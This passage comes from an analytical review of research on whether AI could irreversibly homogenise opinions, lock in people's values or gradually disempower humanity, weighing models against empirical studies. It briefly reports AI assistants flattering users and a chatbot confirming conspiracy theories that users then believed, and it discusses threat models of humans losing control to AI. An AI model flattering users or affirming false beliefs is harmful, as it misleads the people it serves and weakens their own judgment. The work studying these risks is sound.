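where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and one AI, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. Above the threshold, repeated confidence grows exponentially while each person's own evidence grows only steadily, so chance errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything that people observe later. This is path dependence in an extreme form. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and that fact-checking also works against the loop.

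They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on a contested topic. Another copy played an authority that summarised the group's opinions and passed them off as expertise. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But language models playing people may defer to authority much more readily than people do, and these agents received no new evidence from the world.

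To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version, since most other causes would act gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

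Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems fair. People may ask a chatbot about fewer political subjects without holding fewer political opinions. The mixed result for the two models is also hard to explain if the loop is strong.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

Personal assistants could slow changes in values in another way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), describes a simulation of 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values. The estimate always lags a little because the assistant builds it from past behaviour. As users rely on the assistant, it pulls them back towards their earlier values. Meanwhile, the society around them changes, and they do best if their values keep up.

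For a single user, the main equations are

- change in the user's values = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in the assistant's estimate = λ(V − M)

where V is the user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the values that best suit current conditions. α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. With the default settings for w (0.05) and λ (0.1), the equations give these approximate results:

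| Assistant's pull (α) | Steps by which the user trails steady change | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 (the default) | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap" that could keep people in this position. In their model, users judge an assistant by how well it matches their own values. If the user and the assistant fall behind together, their values still match, so the user sees no reason to stop. An assistant that flatters its user makes the mismatch even harder to notice.

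In one run, a large shock hit after 30 of 150 steps. Users under a weak pull soon recovered, while those under a strong pull were still far from recovered when the run ended. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but at the default settings the equations imply that these users would have kept recovering after the run, only several times more slowly than those under a weak pull.

Delay gets worse if institutions follow public opinion. If they adapt to people's values as fast as people learn from experience, the equations imply that without assistants, society changes half as fast as outside conditions. With assistants, it changes a third as fast under the default pull and a seventh as fast under the strong one. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" and compare it to economic work on path dependence by Brian Arthur and Douglass North.

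In their model, Tomašev and colleagues treat whatever society is moving towards as an improvement. They concede that this may be wrong, and that attachment to old values could protect people when a society is eroding human rights. They also leave out births and deaths, which matters a great deal for whether lock-in would be permanent, because Karnofsky counts generations replacing one another as one of the biggest sources of change so far.

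### Are people becoming more alike, and would they recover?

There is little direct evidence that AI is making whole populations more uniform. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of various language models. So people who take their opinions from models have a narrower range to choose from, but the study doesn't show that they have become more alike. Qiu and colleagues cite several experiments, mostly in artificial settings, in which groups using AI lost diversity. They also point to a similar debate, which reviews of the research have not settled, about whether recommendation algorithms create echo chambers.

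None of this work tests whether diversity returns once the influence stops. The equations in both models suggest that it would return quickly. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, each person keeps a private tally of their own measurements. If trust in the AI drops to zero, they go back to relying on that tally, and the supposedly permanent false belief disappears at the next step. In the assistant model, a user free of the assistant's pull closes half the gap in about 14 steps. Tomašev and colleagues come closest to testing this in a run where the pull weakens whenever a user falls behind. The user catches up, but if the assistant has been slow to update its estimate, the returning pull moves the user part of the way back.

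Recovery is quick in these models because people never lose the ability to learn for themselves. *The enrichment paradox* models skills that decay, and there recovery takes centuries. The speed of recovery therefore depends largely on whether people who rely on AI keep the habit of forming their own judgments, and the conversation data cannot show whether they do.

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. But participants may have kept their new views because the arguments against the conspiracy theories were good.

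Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. Removing the extension after a year and continuing to measure users' opinions for another year would provide a first test of whether those opinions recover. Like a limited trial of AI companions, this test would reveal little about norms.

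## Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose the power to reverse a change

People who still form their own judgments may notice that something has gone wrong, but that is no use to them if they lack the power to change it. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, who think this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. They make six main claims:

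1. Large social systems such as economies and governments mostly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems useful partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
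4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen the others. A rich company can lobby for favourable laws, for example, and then use those laws to get richer.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

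In the economy, firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. People lose wages, and with them much of their influence as customers, so firms have less reason to make what people want. In culture, AI produces more of the songs, arguments and companionship that people used to get from one another. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who is otherwise critical of the paper, praises its point that ideas that made people unproductive used to die out with the societies that held them, and that this limit disappears if AI does the work.

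The state is perhaps the most worrying case. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," says David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that this need is why Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries.

### The step that makes the loss permanent

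The first five claims support the idea that people could lose influence, but they don't show that people could never regain it. Social systems have often drifted away from what people want. For example, British factories employed young children for decades before Parliament restricted the practice, and the reform lasted.

Two things helped bring about such corrections. Neglecting people eventually weakened institutions, since sick and uneducated people make poor workers and soldiers. People could also organise, for instance by striking or by voting a government out. The argument that disempowerment would be permanent depends on AI weakening both. If AI only stopped neglect from harming institutions, voters could still force a reform. Neglectful institutions would still run short of capable workers and have to change if AI only made people worse at organising.

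Gradual disempowerment could become practically irreversible because, unlike most changes, it would reduce people's will, knowledge and resources to undo it. People might come to believe that handing over power was right, would depend on AI for advice, and would have less money.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let x be people's influence, from 0 to 1, and suppose AI adoption removes a fixed amount, d, every year. People win some back, and there are two ways to model how much:

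- with a constant ability to organise, they regain 0.2 × (1 − x) a year
- with an ability that depends on their remaining influence, they regain 0.2 × x × (1 − x) a year

If d is 0.03, influence settles at 85% in the first case and about 82% in the second. If d then doubles to 0.06, influence in the first case falls to 70%, and it returns to 85% if d goes back to 0.03. In the second case, people can never regain more than 0.05 a year, so influence keeps falling. For about four decades, they could still recover by bringing d back to 0.03. Once influence drops below about 18%, that is no longer enough, and the further influence falls, the more they would have to reduce d to recover.

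The numbers are invented, but the debate is mainly about the difference between the two cases. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires something like the second case. Claims one to five could be true in either.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes one way the second case could happen. Governments keep moving experts and money from prevention to the latest crisis, until they no longer have the staff to plan ahead or to challenge what AI systems recommend. Rebuilding that capacity would then compete for money with AI systems that seem to do the job better. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. The paper usefully explains how reversal could become harder, but its simulation assumes a point of no return, so it can't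 be evidence that one exists.

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial precedent. They need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are autocracies. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that people can keep control of a state that needs their money less, provided they had firm control to begin with. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its police, army and ministries, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that might not need its citizens for that work.

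### Kasirzadeh's accumulative route

Gradual change could also end in collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, smaller harms from AI build up and interact until society has lost its resilience. A modest shock then causes failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation collapses beyond recovery. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

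Her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to manage.

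In Kulveit's account, people could lose their say in how society works without any collapse, even while the economy grows and public services run normally. This fits Uuk and colleagues' definition of irreversible change better than Kasirzadeh's account does, because social structures and norms change for the worse without a disaster. Kasirzadeh's route would be easier to notice, at least at the end.

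The two accounts also explain permanence differently. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why people couldn't reverse the change, whereas Kasirzadeh mostly builds permanence into the definition, since her hypothesis is about "unrecoverable collapse". She explains well why a weakened society might collapse, but less fully why the survivors could not rebuild.

Kasirzadeh co-authored the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, which cites the MISTER scenario in its introduction. Both accounts fit the taxonomy's claim that systemic risks usually accumulate and rarely have a single source. A harm can accumulate and still be reversible, just as people can pay off debts that have built up. But reversal is easiest early on, when the harm is still small and few people see a reason to act.

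### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress, include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

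He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The EU, China and the United States have different institutions and regulate AI differently, so he expects them to follow different paths. This is a strong objection to a claim that disempowerment would be permanent worldwide, because a country that kept people in charge could help others or serve as an example to them. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that competition puts any country that holds back at a disadvantage.

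The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does mention resistance. In one of her feedback loops, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Her diagram of the accumulative route also has a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries.

Jedlička's historical cases support his argument less than they appear to. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and it is disputed whether employers will keep needing them. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while people still have something to withhold. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt could settle a society's path permanently, and that people could still lose control of AI for good. His argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but the decline could still be permanent.

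Davidson objects that if AI systems do what their owners want, people can live off their investments or taxes on AI companies, and can use honest AI advisers to notice problems and coordinate. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require either misaligned AI or a small group taking power from everyone else, which are both familiar risks that don't need a new name.

Formal ownership may not bring real control, though. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. People who lived entirely off investments would also depend more on the state to protect their property than people do today, when someone who loses their savings can usually still get a job. But the royal example also supports Davidson, because English kings lost their power partly through a civil war and an execution, not just through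 drift, and they could see what was happening.

A more general hope is that institutions will adapt to AI, as they did to aviation, nuclear energy and modern medicine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this record as a real reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. The record shows that safeguards can improve, but not that they will improve fast enough. It is also less reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about accidents. Aviation regulators learned from crashes that killed people on a known date, but gradual disempowerment might never produce a comparable event.

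### Evidence from conversations with AI

Nobody has observed a society lose control of itself in this way, but researchers have measured smaller changes that should appear early if the argument is right, starting with how individuals use AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. An AI model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

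Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the severe problems, at 0.076% of conversations. Even at this low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

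Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory the AI had confirmed. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had acted in a way that seemed to go against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably minimums, because many people never return to the chat to report what happened. The figures could also be too high. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. With outcomes this rare, even a few false alarms in every thousand conversations would outnumber the real cases.

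The study therefore shows some harm to individuals, but it has no comparison group to show what the same people would have believed or done without AI. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, but new models may have contributed, or the people giving feedback may have changed.

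Privacy rules limited the study to single conversations, so it could not show whether anyone recovered. But most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, and conversations of this kind received more positive ratings than average, which suggests that many users saw no reason to reverse the change.

### Companions and loneliness

Studies of AI companions test more directly whether AI changes relationships. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The experiments are good evidence that the companions caused the improvement, but none lasted more than a week.

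A longer trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had less encouraging results. It randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks, by text or voice and on personal or impersonal subjects. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

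Neither study measured what happened to people's friendships after they gave up the chatbot, and a claim about reversibility would need that evidence. Jedlička reviews research on whether AI replaces human bonds in the long run and finds no conclusive evidence yet. He does cite a 2026 study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, though bonds that form quickly may also fade quickly.

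### Lost skills and skills never learned

The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

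A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, since a missed adenoma may become cancer. AI is a plausible cause, but the study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. It also involved only 19 doctors. Budzyń and colleagues didn't test whether the doctors' skills returned after some time without AI. The skills probably would return, at least in part, because all of these doctors were highly experienced before they used it.

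AI may also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one. When they then took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem. Random assignment makes it clear that AI caused the lower scores. But the exam came soon after the practice, and a teacher could presumably repair the damage in a few lessons.

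As Sharma and colleagues point out, losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have satellite navigation, and hardly anyone is less free as a result. Whether the loss is permanent depends more on whether enough people keep the skill to teach it to others. For example, a hospital can send its doctors for retraining only while some doctors can still do the work unaided.

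### Labour's share of income

If AI were making workers unnecessary across the economy, labour's share of income should eventually fall. Kulveit and colleagues put that share at about 60% and describe it as stable. The figure is lower in official US statistics, where employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two figures measure. The US figure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, while estimates near 60% usually include it. The US figure also divides by all domestic income, including taxes on production that go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose employees received 50% of the total, self-employed work earned another 5%, and those taxes took 6%. Including self-employed work and excluding the taxes would give a labour share of 55 ÷ 94, or about 59%.

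It makes more sense to compare the US figure with its own past, and it has clearly fallen over the last half-century. Workers can still earn more as their share falls. If total income doubled while labour's share dropped from 60% to 50%, workers as a group would earn two-thirds more. The decline doesn't show that AI is responsible, since the share was already well below its 1970 level before ChatGPT existed, and economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. The share has risen before, notably in the late 1990s, but employers were then competing for workers they couldn't replace.

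Labour's share of national income is also an imperfect measure of the power that Kulveit and colleagues worry people will lose. Workers who receive a small share could still be able to stop production by walking out. Employers could also keep paying a generous share, out of habit or goodwill, after they had stopped needing the workers. The income figures would then look healthy even though people had already lost much of their power to object if the payments stopped.
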